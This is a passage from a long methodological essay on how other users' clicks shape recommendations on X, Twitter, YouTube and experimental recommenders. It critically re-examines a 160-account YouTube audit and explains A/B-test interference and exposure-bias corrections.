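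2. It drops the weak links and groups the accounts into about 145,000 communities. Each of these accounts belongs to at most one.
3. Every user gets a vector of interests, based on which communities the accounts they follow belong to.
4. A new post starts with an empty vector. Each time someone likes the post, the software adds that person's interest vector to it.

So a post's position depends entirely on who has liked it. Take a reader whose interests are 0.8 in a cycling community and 0.6 in a cooking one, and a post about a café on a cycle route. Two people interested only in cooking like it, so its vector is (0, 2). If the software measures the match by cosine similarity, the match with the reader is 0.60. One pure cyclist likes the post, the vector becomes (1, 2), and the match jumps to 0.89. Then another hundred cooks like it, and the match drops back to 0.61. A hundred likes have made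 the post a worse fit for her, though none of those people objected to anything. (Another part of the system may still reward the post for being popular.)

In 2023 Twitter said the communities ranged from a few thousand people, for groups of friends, to hundreds of millions, for news or pop culture. Two people in one of the largest communities may therefore have little in common. Twitter redrew the communities every three weeks, but updated a post's position in real time as people liked it.

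There was some reason to think X had given the method up. Its May 2026 documentation described only the neural search as a source of posts from outside a user's network. But the code X released that August includes SimClusters, and Antipov reports that it looks for such posts alongside the neural search. X therefore still appears to use it, though the figure of 145,000 communities may be out of date, since the program that produces them has 2020 in its file name. (X's user-run discussion groups, confusingly also called Communities, were a separate feature. Engadget's *X is shutting down its Communities feature* reported that they would close in May, and that fewer than 0.4% of users had used them.)

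Antipov also found comments on the August code in which X's engineers wrote that a person's reaction to a post mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly.

### What happened when Twitter began suggesting accounts

Documentation can show that a recommender uses other people's behaviour, but not how much this affects what a person is shown. Ordinary usage data are weak evidence of this, because similar people may change in the same way anyway. A sudden change to the recommender provides better evidence.

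On 30 July 2010, Twitter launched "Who to Follow", a box that typically suggested three accounts at a time. Many of the suggestions were accounts followed by people the user already followed, so when one of those people followed a new account, it could appear in the user's box without the user doing anything. This example involves follows rather than clicks, but one person's behaviour affects what another is shown in the same way.

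*The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. New follows rose 22%, from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Every group of accounts gained new followers faster than before, but the increase was about 15% for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and about 50% for those with more than 100,000.

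The obvious explanation is that Twitter suggested famous accounts disproportionately often. Su and colleagues tested it and found otherwise. They modelled the algorithm as a two-step walk, which picks a random account that the user follows and then a random account which that one follows. In a network wired at random, apart from how many accounts each person follows and is followed by, the chance that the walk ends at account $j$ is very nearly

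$$P(\text{suggest } j) \approx \frac{\text{number of } j\text{'s followers}}{\text{number of follows in the whole network}}$$

An account with a hundred times as many followers is suggested a hundred times as often, so suggestions per follower stay the same. If people accepted all suggestions equally often, every account's follower count would grow by the same percentage each day. In Twitter's logs, suggestions per follower were roughly constant, varying by no more than a factor of two. The most popular accounts got somewhat fewer per follower, probably because Twitter had adjusted the algorithm to favour variety.

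The inequality comes from differences in how fast accounts were already growing. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, while those with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3%. If the suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both daily rates, a figure Su and colleagues use as an illustration, the largest accounts grow 50% faster than before and the smaller ones 17% faster, which is close to what happened.

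The match is partly luck, since it leaves out how people responded to the suggestions. They accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion, perhaps because they recognised the names or because Twitter had too little data to suggest obscure accounts well. The records of suggestions and responses also date from October 2015, because Twitter no longer had the ones from the launch.

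Su and colleagues attribute the jump in follows to the box, since Twitter released no other major product at the time. This is convincing evidence that the box increased total follows, but weaker evidence that users influenced one another, because the comparison includes every effect of the box, even reminding people to follow someone. The lasting effects are also uncertain. Some of the new follows would have happened later anyway, and without personalised suggestions people might have turned to published lists of recommended accounts, which could have favoured the famous even more.

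The overall change to the network was small. Accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer received 75% of new follows before the launch and 71% after it. But each follow affects later suggestions, since it places the followed account within two steps of everyone who follows the new follower. Simulations of retraining can produce a similar concentration of popularity.

### When two groups in an experiment share their data

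Some of the best evidence that users influence what others are shown comes from engineers trying to remove that influence from A/B tests. In these tests, companies compare recommenders by giving one randomly chosen group of users a new algorithm (the treatment) while another group keeps the old one (the control). The comparison assumes that neither group affects the other, but both algorithms usually train on the same pool of data, so each learns from what the other's users did. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

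They model the outcome for user $i$, such as how often the user engages with recommendations, as a direct effect of the user's algorithm plus a sum of influences from everybody else. Leaving out a term for the size of the catalogue, it is

$$Y_i = \beta_{z_i} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\gamma_{z_i z_j}$$

The variable $z_i$ is 1 if user $i$ has the treatment algorithm and 0 if they have the control. The direct effect is $\beta$, and the benefit of learning from another user's data is $\gamma$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is large when users $i$ and $j$ are alike, and close to zero for most pairs of people on a global service.

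A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead a company. Suppose the new algorithm shows people more untested items. Many of them are duds, which reduces clicks by two per hundred recommendations. But showing untested items also uncovers good ones that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If everyone had the algorithm, this better data would add three clicks per hundred, for a net gain of one. In a test that splits users evenly, both groups benefit equally from the discoveries, so the comparison shows only the loss of two, and the company rejects the better algorithm.

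Brennan and colleagues tested for this effect on a large, unnamed recommender used by millions of people. (Six of the nine researchers worked at Google.) They promoted recently published items in some countries and not others, because assigning whole countries reduces influence between friends in different groups. The algorithm in the control countries stayed the same, but engagement with recent items still rose more in those whose users had previously consumed much of the same content as users in treated countries. The shared model probably learned from treated users' clicks which new items people liked, then recommended those items to similar people elsewhere.

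Countries were not randomly assigned their degree of overlap, so this is a correlation, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not rigorous proof. Countries with much in common might all have been turning to newer material anyway. But that general trend should have shown up in both groups, and among the treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference. Treated users may still have been getting so much recent material already that a trend could not add to it.

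In the worst cases in their simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items, the bias made an ordinary A/B test overstate how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The error often shrank as more users got the algorithm, which makes sense if the algorithm had been benefiting from what the other algorithm's recommendations had revealed.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when such a test makes the worse algorithm look better. Their "greedy" algorithm always shows the item with the best record so far. Used alone, it can settle on a mediocre item after an unlucky start and never try the better one again, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of recommendations, $T$. A rival that occasionally tries other items has losses that grow only in proportion to $\log T$. When the two share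 data, the greedy algorithm learns from its rival's trials, so its losses stop growing and it looks like the better algorithm. If the company then adopts it for everyone, the trials stop and its losses grow in proportion to $T$ again.

Sharing data can make the worse algorithm come out ahead, but not when that algorithm is worse because it experiments too much. Li, Wang and Wang also suggest that companies check overall results as they expand a test. If results get worse as more users are moved to the apparent winner, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

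The simplest fix is to train each algorithm only on its own users' clicks, but this leaves each with less data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes training both algorithms on the pooled data and weighting each record. A separate model estimates how likely each record was to come from either group, and each algorithm then gives less weight to records that its own group would rarely have produced.

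People outside these companies can't split the training data, but they can record what many accounts click and what those accounts are shown later, as Tan and colleagues did with 160 automated accounts on YouTube.

### Coordinated accounts

If strangers' clicks affect a person's page, a group of accounts can click together to push something onto it. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated this using public records of news reading (MIND), film ratings (MovieLens) and music listening (LastFM). Each main run had 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, 40 of which the coordinated accounts promoted. In each of 30 rounds, the recommender gave every user a list of ten items, and the users' responses affected the next lists.

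The main measure is the share of places on ordinary users' lists that the targets occupied. An identical run without the coordinated activity provides a baseline, so items that would have appeared anyway don't count. The gains, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Data | Random lists | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, similar users' behaviour and other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
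| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

The random lists served as a control. They contained the same targets and the accounts clicked just as much, but the clicks had no effect because a random list doesn't depend on them. Among systems based on learned vectors, the effect of coordination varied widely. On the music data, coordination gained 25.9 points with one standard method and 1.5 with another, although both learned from the same records. A third method, tested on films, hardly responded until there were a great many fake profiles.

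The large numbers warrant caution because the coordinated accounts made 1,120 interactions, which is a lot for a population of 200. When the researchers kept the number of interactions fixed and raised the population to 1,000, the gains on the music data fell. A real campaign might or might not grow with its audience. Platforms also have defences that the simulation leaves out, such as X's safeguard against organised reporting.

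Another weakness is that a formula rather than real people produced the clicks that went back into the system. For the news data, the researchers also tried a formula fitted to real clicks, and the gain rose from 8.5 to 10.2 points. This is mildly reassuring, since the fitted formula was only moderately better than guessing at predicting who would click.

CoSimRec reports exposure and response separately, and its authors are careful not to treat either as persuasion. Nothing in the simulation measures anyone's opinions.

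Of the defences tested that didn't depend on knowing which items were targets, penalising items whose clicks arrived in suspiciously synchronised bursts worked best. It reduced the targets' exposure on all three datasets. Making the lists more varied often didn't help, and sometimes increased the targets' share, because it changed which items competed with the targets without lowering the targets' scores. The synchronisation penalty relied on error-free detection, which no platform has. Fans waiting for a new album, people following an emergency and people organising a protest also click in bursts.

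## Do a community's clicks predict later exposure? A YouTube experiment with 160 accounts

In April 2026, Tan and colleagues published an attempt to detect other accounts' influence from outside a platform. They ran 160 automated accounts on YouTube, recorded what the site recommended and what the accounts clicked, and tested whose clicks best predicted each account's later recommendations. The clicks of similar accounts predicted these at least as well as the account's own clicks did. This is much stronger evidence about prediction than about whether the accounts influenced one another, because several features of the design could produce the same result even if no account affected any other.

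### The accounts and their script

The experiment mainly tested whether YouTube recommends different political content to accounts with stereotypically male and female tastes. The 80 "male-coded" accounts watched videos about cars, sport and gaming, and the 80 "female-coded" accounts watched how-to and style videos and YouTube's People & Blogs category. These labels refer only to viewing habits. Tan and colleagues took the split from earlier research on which categories men and women prefer. All 160 accounts also watched News & Politics.

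Each account started with ten chosen videos, eight from its gendered categories and two about politics, and then followed YouTube's recommendations for 150 steps. At each step, the program logged the recommended videos and clicked one, following a rule that sent 80% of clicks to the gendered categories and 20% to News & Politics. Most pauses between clicks were short and a few were long, to imitate the bursts in which people browse.

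The accounts collected 509,336 exposures, or about 21 per step, and 78,728 of them were political. The average account had about 490 political exposures but only about 30 political clicks.

### Different hobbies, different politics

Over the last 50 steps, News & Politics made up 17.2% of recommendations to the female-coded accounts and 13.4% of recommendations to the male-coded accounts. The male-coded accounts got more of their own hobbies, at 53% of recommendations compared with 48% for the female-coded accounts.

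Tan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a language model, to sort the political videos into 21 policy issues. When they checked a tenth of its answers by hand, 89% were right. Some of the largest differences, as percentages of each group's political exposures, were these:

| Issue | Male-coded | Female-coded | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 24.5 | 17.3 | 0.043 |
| Law and crime | 17.8 | 9.4 | 0.000005 |
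| International affairs | 11.4 | 15.1 | 0.009 |
| Culture and arts | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.003 |
| Environment | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.002 |

With 21 comparisons, about one should fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0024, and only law and crime and the environment pass. The gap in law and crime is convincing by any standard. The gap in defence, the largest issue for both groups, is less so. (Several of the published p-values, including the one for defence, don't match a t-test recalculated from the published averages and spreads, so the paper may have used a different test from the one it names.)

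The two groups' political exposures did not divide along left-right lines. Right-leaning videos made up 11.5% of political exposures for male-coded accounts and 12.5% for female-coded ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Male-coded accounts got a somewhat larger share of left-leaning videos (22.9% against 18.0%, p = 0.07) and a smaller share of neutral ones (63.3% against 70.9%). The language model classified each video's slant from its title and news source, so a slanted video with a bland title would count as neutral.

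The accounts differed only in their hobbies, so a recommender with no concept of gender would produce the same differences if people who watch car videos also tend to watch crime stories. Tan and colleagues call these differences gender bias. *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (Nagler, 2026) describes something similar in 36,659 episodes of leading American podcasts from 2024. It found that tastes for masculine or feminine entertainment, more than ideology, sorted listeners into audiences that heard different political messages on non-political shows.

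A woman who watches style videos gets the same recommendations under either explanation, but testing more accounts could help separate the two. If gaming-only accounts and car-only accounts differ from each other as much as either differs from the style accounts, "gender" is a poor label for what YouTube is responding to. Researchers could also give accounts identical histories and change only the gender stated in the profile.

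### Linking accounts by what they saw

To study the feedback loop, Tan and colleagues first had to decide which accounts were similar. They built a *co-exposure network*, which links two accounts if YouTube showed them many of the same political videos. Let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if account $i$ saw video $k$ and 0 if it didn't. The weight of the link between accounts $i$ and $j$ is the number of videos that both saw:

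$$w_{ij} = \sum_k x_{ik}\,x_{jk}$$

They kept a link only if this number was above 20, and they repeated the analysis with cut-offs from 10 to 30. They built the main networks, one for each gender coding, from the last 50 steps.

The next task was to divide each network into communities, meaning clusters of accounts with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. The usual measure of how well a division does this is *modularity*, which adds up a score for each community $C$:

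$$Q = \sum_C\left[\frac{L_C}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{D_C}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

$m$ is the total link weight in the network, and $L_C$ is the weight of the links inside the community. $D_C$ is the sum of its members' link totals, which counts links inside the community twice. The first fraction is the share of the network's link weight that lies inside the community, and the squared term is the share expected by chance. Modularity is high when communities contain more link weight than expected by chance. $\gamma$ controls how finely the network is divided, and its standard value is 1.

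For example, suppose six accounts form two triangles joined by a single link, and every link weighs 1. $Q$ is 0.36 if each triangle is a community and 0 if all six accounts form one community. Tan and colleagues searched for a division with a high $Q$ using the *Louvain algorithm*. It starts with every account in its own community, moves accounts between communities whenever this raises $Q$, then merges each community into a single node and repeats the process.

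The male-coded network was denser, with 29% of all possible links compared with 20% for the female-coded one. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the gender labels 1,000 times, a gap this large was rare (p = 0.003). The gap appeared even though the female-coded accounts saw more political videos and so had more chances to overlap. The female-coded network divided more clearly into communities, though this difference was marginally significant. Its communities had themes such as culture, international affairs and the economy, while the male-coded ones mostly centred on crime and defence.

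### Whose clicks predict the next page?

For each account, Tan and colleagues compared four records: its own, the average of the other accounts in its community, the average of accounts with the same gender coding outside its community, and the average of accounts with the opposite coding. Each record was a list of issue shares, such as 20% defence and 10% culture. They divided the run into three stages, apparently of 50 steps each, and estimated two regressions. The first predicts clicks from earlier exposures:

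$$c_{i,t+1,\ell} = \beta_1 e^{\text{self}}_{i,t,\ell} + \beta_2 e^{\text{comm}}_{i,t,\ell} + \beta_3 e^{\text{same}}_{i,t,\ell} + \beta_4 e^{\text{opp}}_{i,t,\ell} + \alpha_\ell + \lambda_t + \eta_g + \varepsilon_{i,t,\ell}$$

In words, the share of issue $\ell$ in an account's clicks at the next stage depends on that issue's share in the four sets of exposures at the current stage. The remaining terms allow for issues that are common everywhere ($\alpha_\ell$), for differences between stages ($\lambda_t$) and between the two gender codings ($\eta_g$), and for chance ($\varepsilon$). The other regression swaps clicks and exposures, and gets its own set of coefficients:

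$$e_{i,t+1,\ell} = \beta_1 c^{\text{self}}_{i,t,\ell} + \beta_2 c^{\text{comm}}_{i,t,\ell} + \beta_3 c^{\text{same}}_{i,t,\ell} + \beta_4 c^{\text{opp}}_{i,t,\ell} + \alpha_\ell + \lambda_t + \eta_g + \varepsilon_{i,t,\ell}$$

The results are standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.45 means that when the predictor is one standard deviation higher, the outcome is on average 0.45 standard deviations higher, with the other predictors held fixed.

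In the regression predicting later clicks from exposures, an account's own exposures had a coefficient of 0.45 and its community's had 0.14. In the regression predicting later exposures from clicks, the account's own clicks and its community's clicks each had a coefficient of 0.36. The two outer sets had negative coefficients.

So the regression shows a tie. Tan and colleagues also describe the community's clicks as the strongest predictor of later exposure, "substantially outperforming" the account's own, but this rests on a separate and simpler comparison. They calculated the cosine similarity between each set's issue shares at one stage and the account's issue shares at the next. The published differences imply the following gaps from the account's own record:

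| | Community | Same coding, outside community | Opposite coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and later exposures | +0.093 | +0.041 | +0.022 |
| Exposures and later clicks | −0.029 | −0.077 | −0.099 |

The community's clicks predict later exposure best, by a margin of 0.093. The account's own clicks predict it worst, behind even the average clicks of accounts with the opposite coding. A car enthusiast's later recommendations looked more like what the style accounts had clicked than what the car enthusiast had. If recommendations followed the clicks of similar accounts, the community's clicks should predict well, but that would not explain why the clicks of the least similar accounts predict better than the account's own.

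This odd result appears in three of the four breakdowns by gender coding and stage. The exception is the male-coded accounts between the second and third stages, whose own clicks predicted later exposure better than either outer set, but not better than the community.

### Ten clicks against 150

The likely explanation is that averaging reduces noise. Each account made only about ten political clicks per stage (a fifth of 50 steps), spread over 21 possible issues, while a community's average pools many more clicks.

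The numbers here are an illustration, not results from the experiment. Suppose that 30% of the political videos YouTube offers to every account in a community are about defence, and that each account picks among them at random. The standard error of the defence share in $n$ clicks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.145 for one account's ten clicks, so an account could easily end up with one defence click or five. For 150 clicks pooled from 15 accounts, it is 0.037. The pooled share is therefore a much better guide to what YouTube is offering, and so to what any one account will see next, even though no account has influenced another in this example.

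The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how large the effect on cosine similarity could be. If $S$ is the sum of the squared true shares, the similarity between the true shares and the shares in $n$ random clicks is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S + (1-S)/n}}$$

The average issue shares of the male-coded accounts give an $S$ of about 0.127. The similarity is then about 0.77 for ten clicks and 0.98 for 150, a gap of 0.21, which is more than twice the 0.093 that Tan and colleagues found. Real accounts have different mixes of issues, which makes a community's average a less accurate guide to any one member and would shrink the gap. Noise alone could therefore account for the community's lead, although this calculation cannot show that it does.

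Noise also explains why the ranking reverses in the other direction, where an account's own exposure record predicts better than its community's. An account had about 164 political exposures per stage, so its own record is already precise and gains little from averaging.

The regression has the same weakness. In *The perils of peer effects*, Angrist (2014) demonstrated it with census data on the wages of 729,695 American men. A man's wages appeared to depend on his own schooling, with a coefficient of 0.076, and slightly on the average schooling in his state, with a coefficient of 0.029. When Angrist added random errors to the men's recorded schooling, the coefficient on a man's own schooling fell to 0.052 and the coefficient on the state average rose to 0.046, although the influence of educated neighbours had not changed. The errors mostly cancelled out in the state averages, so the coefficient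 on the state average picked up part of the effect of a man's own schooling.

Angrist's added errors left the schooling records with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of their variation was genuine. Ten clicks are probably a less reliable measure. For law and crime among male-coded accounts, chance variation in ten random clicks would be about as large as the real differences between accounts, which gives a reliability of roughly 0.5. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025) also found that two common estimators tended to detect peer effects that weren't there, and that measurement error alone was enough to create a high risk of this.

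Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared individual videos instead of issues. They used the *Jaccard overlap*, which divides the number of videos in both sets by the number in at least one. This measure depends heavily on the sizes of the sets. Ten clicked videos can have an overlap of at most 0.06 with 164 recommended ones, even if every clicked video reappears. A pooled set of 150 clicked videos could reach 0.91. If the community's set combined its members' clicks, its larger size gave it a higher maximum overlap.

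The existing data allow an easy test of whether averaging explains this result. Replacing the community's average with ten random clicks from the community would make both records equally noisy. If the community's clicks still predict later exposure at least as well as the account's own clicks, averaging is not the explanation.

### Other ways to get prediction without influence

The regression of later exposures on clicks leaves out the account's own earlier exposures, a serious omission because a page usually resembles the one before it. Suppose YouTube keeps showing an account mostly defence videos. The other members of its community were grouped with it because they see the same kind of videos, so they mostly click on defence videos too. Their clicks will then predict the account's next page, even though YouTube would have shown it the same page if they had all stopped clicking.

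Adding $e_{i,t,\ell}$ to the regression would deal with much of this, and Tan and colleagues already have the data. It could also remove some genuine influence. If the community's clicks early in a stage changed what the account saw later in that stage, the account's exposures would already include that effect. Shorter stages would reduce this problem but increase the noise, because each would contain even fewer political clicks.

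Part of the prediction also follows from how communities are defined. Accounts are grouped together because they saw the same videos, and the regression then tests whether the community helps predict what its members see. How circular this is depends on when the accounts saw those videos. The main network comes from the last 50 steps, but the paper doesn't specify which steps define the communities in the regression. If they are also the last 50, the analysis groups accounts by what they saw in the third stage and uses those groups to "predict" that same exposure.

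Tan and colleagues report that the later communities closely matched earlier ones, with a continuity score of 0.995 for the male-coded accounts and 0.88 for the female-coded ones. The choice of window may therefore make little difference for the male-coded accounts. It could matter more for the female-coded accounts, for which the community's clicks were also a relatively stronger predictor of later exposure. However, stable communities don't help with the problem of the missing earlier exposures. Accounts with similar pages went on having similar pages, so one member's clicks could predict another's page without affecting it.

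News events are another source of spurious prediction. The accounts paused for random lengths of time, so they would not all have reached a given step on the same day. Two accounts browsing during the same crisis would see many of the same clips and would therefore tend to end up in the same community. The regression adjusts for the stage but not for the date. Economists call such events common shocks, and Angrist's example is the weather shared by people in the same village.

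The negative coefficients on the outer sets are partly a result of arithmetic, so they are weaker evidence that YouTube pushes groups apart than they seem. Law and crime made up 17.8% of political exposures for male-coded accounts and 9.4% for female-coded ones, an average of 13.6%. The regression removes the average for each issue, which leaves the male-coded accounts 4.2 points above it and the female-coded accounts 4.2 points below. If clicks follow the same pattern, high values for one group go with low values for the other on any issue that divides them. In that case, the negative coefficient on the opposite coding mostly reflects the gender differences already found.

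Scripted accounts have no tastes that could change during the experiment, but the script here controlled only how often an account clicked on politics. If the script chose among the available political videos without regard to issue, each account's clicks were a small random sample of the political videos on its page. The 0.45 link from exposures to later clicks would then measure how steady the pages were, not how anyone reacted to them.

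A person's clicks contain more information than the scripted ones did. If someone opens every story about housing and ignores the rest, a recommender could use that interest, which it couldn't learn from the page alone. Real viewers' own clicks might therefore predict later exposure considerably better than scripted clicks did. Even if an automated account's own clicks and its community's clicks predict exposure equally well, the same may not be true for real viewers.

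### What the simulation adds

Tan and colleagues also built a simulation to see whether collaborative filtering could produce politically different groups from a neutral start. Each simulated user has a gender label and 21 weights, one for each political issue, representing how prominent that issue is in what the user receives. The weights start out random, so the two gender groups have no systematic differences at first.

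At each step, the system calculates how similar every pair of users is, with a bonus $\beta$ if their labels match:

$$S_{ij} = \cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j) + \beta\,\delta(g_i,g_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is user $i$'s list of weights, and $\delta(g_i,g_j)$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The chance that user $i$ receives content from user $j$ is proportional to $\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the system favours the most similar users. At low temperatures, a tiny bonus can produce a strong preference. With a bonus of 0.02 and a temperature of 0.01 (values chosen here for illustration), a user with the same label is 7.4 times as likely to be the source as an equally similar user with the other label. In a population of 80 and 80, about 88% of content would come from a user's own group. At a temperature of 0.1, the same-label user is only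 1.2 times as likely to be the source, and about 55% of content would come from the user's own group.

User $i$'s weight on each issue $\ell$ then changes according to

$$x_{i,\ell}(t+1) \propto x_{i,\ell}(t)\left[1 + \alpha\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\,x_{j,\ell}(t)\right]$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance just described, $\alpha$ sets the speed of change, and $\propto$ means that the system rescales the user's 21 new weights to sum to 1. Issues already prominent for both the user and the user's sources grow fastest, and the rest shrink. If the two groups mostly receive content from their own members, small random differences between them can grow over the 150 steps until the groups have different leading issues.

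In the model, a weak preference for similar accounts, combined with little randomness and a reinforcing update, is enough to separate two groups. Tan and colleagues say that this does not identify how YouTube works. The model assumes the preference for matching labels, and nothing else in it distinguishes the two groups. The assumption has some basis, because the real accounts with the same coding made most of their clicks in the same few categories, and an ordinary collaborative filter would treat them as similar.

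The simulation can't explain why male-coded accounts got more crime stories and female-coded ones more culture. Its group labels are interchangeable, so in half of all runs it should give the crime stories to the other group, and the average difference for any one issue should be close to zero. Tan and colleagues compare the average simulated differences with the real ones and find a good match. This match can only be in the size of the gaps, presumably after the issues are ranked by gap size.

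The simulation also contains no clicks. Its users absorb whatever they receive, so it can't show whether a community's clicks predict later exposure better than a user's own. A more useful version would give each simulated account ten political clicks per stage, switch off all influence between accounts, and run the paper's regressions on the output. If the regressions returned two coefficients of about 0.36, this setup would be enough to explain the original result.

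### Related studies

The experiment appears to have no published replication or scholarly reply yet. In the trade press, Tubefilter's *Are male and female social media accounts floating in gendered political bubbles?* (2026) focused on the gender differences.

Earlier audits used the same general method to study how an account's own history affects its recommendations, but they didn't look at neighbours. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) describes automated accounts that watched videos of one political leaning and then recorded YouTube's homepage and a trail of "up next" recommendations. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with accounts that had started on Democratic or Republican videos, and found that the two sides' feeds were skewed to different degrees. ISD's *Men, algorithms and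 how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026) followed three accounts for two weeks to see what YouTube recommends to young men.

Research on real viewers makes it more plausible that the communities exist, but not that they influence what their members are shown. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* summarises work that found distinct communities of viewers with similar tastes in political videos, most of whom stayed in the same community from month to month. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found that the site favours videos similar to the one a person is watching. A recommender that did only this, ignoring other people's behaviour, would still show similar pages to accounts with similar histories. An outsider could therefore find communities whose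 clicks predicted their members' exposures even on a site without collaborative filtering.

### Randomising the neighbours' clicks

A placebo test would be an easy first check. Angrist describes a well-known study that found obesity clustering among friends and concluded that it spreads socially. Other researchers then found that friends' heights were also correlated, even though height doesn't spread. The equivalent here is to run the regression backwards in time, testing whether a community's clicks "predict" what an account saw in the previous stage, which those clicks can't have changed. If the backward coefficient is as large as the forward one, most of the prediction probably comes from lasting similarity.

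But only an experiment that changes some accounts' clicks and measures what happens to others can settle the question. Angrist considers designs of this kind, in which the researcher changes people's peers independently of the people themselves, the most convincing evidence of peer effects. (In his view, they have mostly found little.)

On YouTube, all 160 accounts could run the usual script for 50 steps, and the researchers would form communities from those steps alone. They would then pick half of the communities at random, and half of the accounts within each of those. The chosen accounts would direct all their political clicks to one uncommon issue, such as energy, which made up only 2.3% of political exposures for both gender codings. They would have to open the videos directly, because YouTube recommends too few of them. All other accounts would continue with the usual script.

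The altered accounts' own recommendations don't matter for this test. The outcome is how much energy content appears for the *untouched* members of the chosen communities, compared with accounts in communities where nobody changed:

$$\delta = \overline{e}_{\text{energy}}(\text{untouched, neighbours altered}) - \overline{e}_{\text{energy}}(\text{no neighbours altered})$$

Because the altered communities were chosen at random, stable pages, shared news and noisy click records should affect altered and unaltered communities equally. A clear positive difference between the two groups would mean that the neighbours' clicks had changed the untouched accounts' recommendations.

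Energy's share varied between accounts by about three percentage points. With 40 untouched accounts in the altered communities and 80 in the others, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a moderate rise, from 2.3% to about 4%. If accounts in the same community tend to change together, the researchers would need more accounts or a larger rise to detect an effect.

They would also have to run the same number of accounts on both sides at the same times, because automated accounts can interfere with each other in ways unrelated to learning from clicks. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) reports an experiment on Google's advertising in which a browser running alone received more different ads than one running beside seven others (37 against 25 in one trial and 57 against 52 in another), although none of the browsers clicked on an ad.

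A null result would be harder to interpret. YouTube's recommendations draw on so many real viewers that 40 scripted accounts may be too few to affect them, even if similar people's clicks matter a great deal on the site as a whole. This is also a reason to doubt that the 160 accounts influenced one another in the original experiment. Their communities may simply have been proxies for much larger audiences of real people with the same hobbies. Using videos with very few views could make an effect easier to detect, because 40 more views would be a noticeable share of the total, but it could also distort what real viewers are recommended.

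YouTube could run the test on a far larger scale by changing the recommendations of randomly chosen users and following similar users whose algorithm stayed the same. The closest published example is the country experiment by Brennan and colleagues, who measured the overlap in viewing before the experiment began, so the results could not have shaped the groups. YouTube could also randomly vary how many of a person's closest matches get the changed recommendations. If similar users' clicks matter, the effect on that person's page should grow with the number of matches who get them.

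## What happens when a recommender is retrained on clicks it caused

Because of exposure bias, the click log used for retraining reflects the old model's choices as well as people's tastes. If engineers ignore this, the new model treats some of those choices as people's tastes, and its own choices then shape the next log. Most of the evidence about this slow loop comes from theory and simulation.

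### Counting clicks but not showings

Suppose a site shows item A 900 times and gets 90 clicks, and shows item B 100 times and gets 15. People click A on 10% of showings and B on 15%, so B is the better recommendation. If the site ranks by total clicks, though, it puts A first, with a lead of six to one. If the top item then gets 950 of the next 1,000 showings, A gains another 95 clicks and B gains seven or eight. A's lead grows to more than eight to one, and the wrong ranking looks better supported because the log is larger.

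Even if people's tastes stay the same, whether the gap widens depends on how steeply showings increase with clicks. If the site divides the next 1,000 showings in proportion to the last round's clicks, A's showings fall from 900 to 857, because people click B more often when they see it. B overtakes A after six rounds and eventually takes nearly all the showings. If the site instead divides them in proportion to the squares of the click counts, A gets 973 and B never catches up.

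Exposure bias also distorts the tests that engineers use to choose a new model. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that a test on logged clicks favours algorithms similar to the one that produced the log. For example, many researchers test on ratings from MovieLens, a film site that uses collaborative filtering, and this probably gives collaborative filters an advantage.

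### Weighting each click by its chance of exposure

The standard correction is *inverse-propensity weighting*. An item's propensity, $\pi$, is its chance of being shown, and each click counts as $1/\pi$ clicks. If every visit to the site shows either A or B, their propensities are 0.9 and 0.1:

$$\text{A: } \frac{90}{0.9} = 100 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{15}{0.1} = 150$$

These are estimates of how many clicks each item would have received if the site had shown it on all 1,000 visits. With one propensity per item, the method just compares click rates. It is more useful when the chance of exposure differs between users, because each click can then have its own weight.

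The disadvantage is high variance. Over $n$ visits, if people click an item with probability $y$ when they see it, the standard deviation of its weighted total is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n\,\pi y\,(1-\pi y)}}{\pi}$$

The standard deviation is about 10 for A and 38 for B, so chance would still put A ahead in roughly one log in ten. If the site had shown B on only 1% of visits, each click on B would count as 100 and the standard deviation would be 122, nearly as large as the estimate. The method can't help with an item the site never shows, because there are no clicks to weight.

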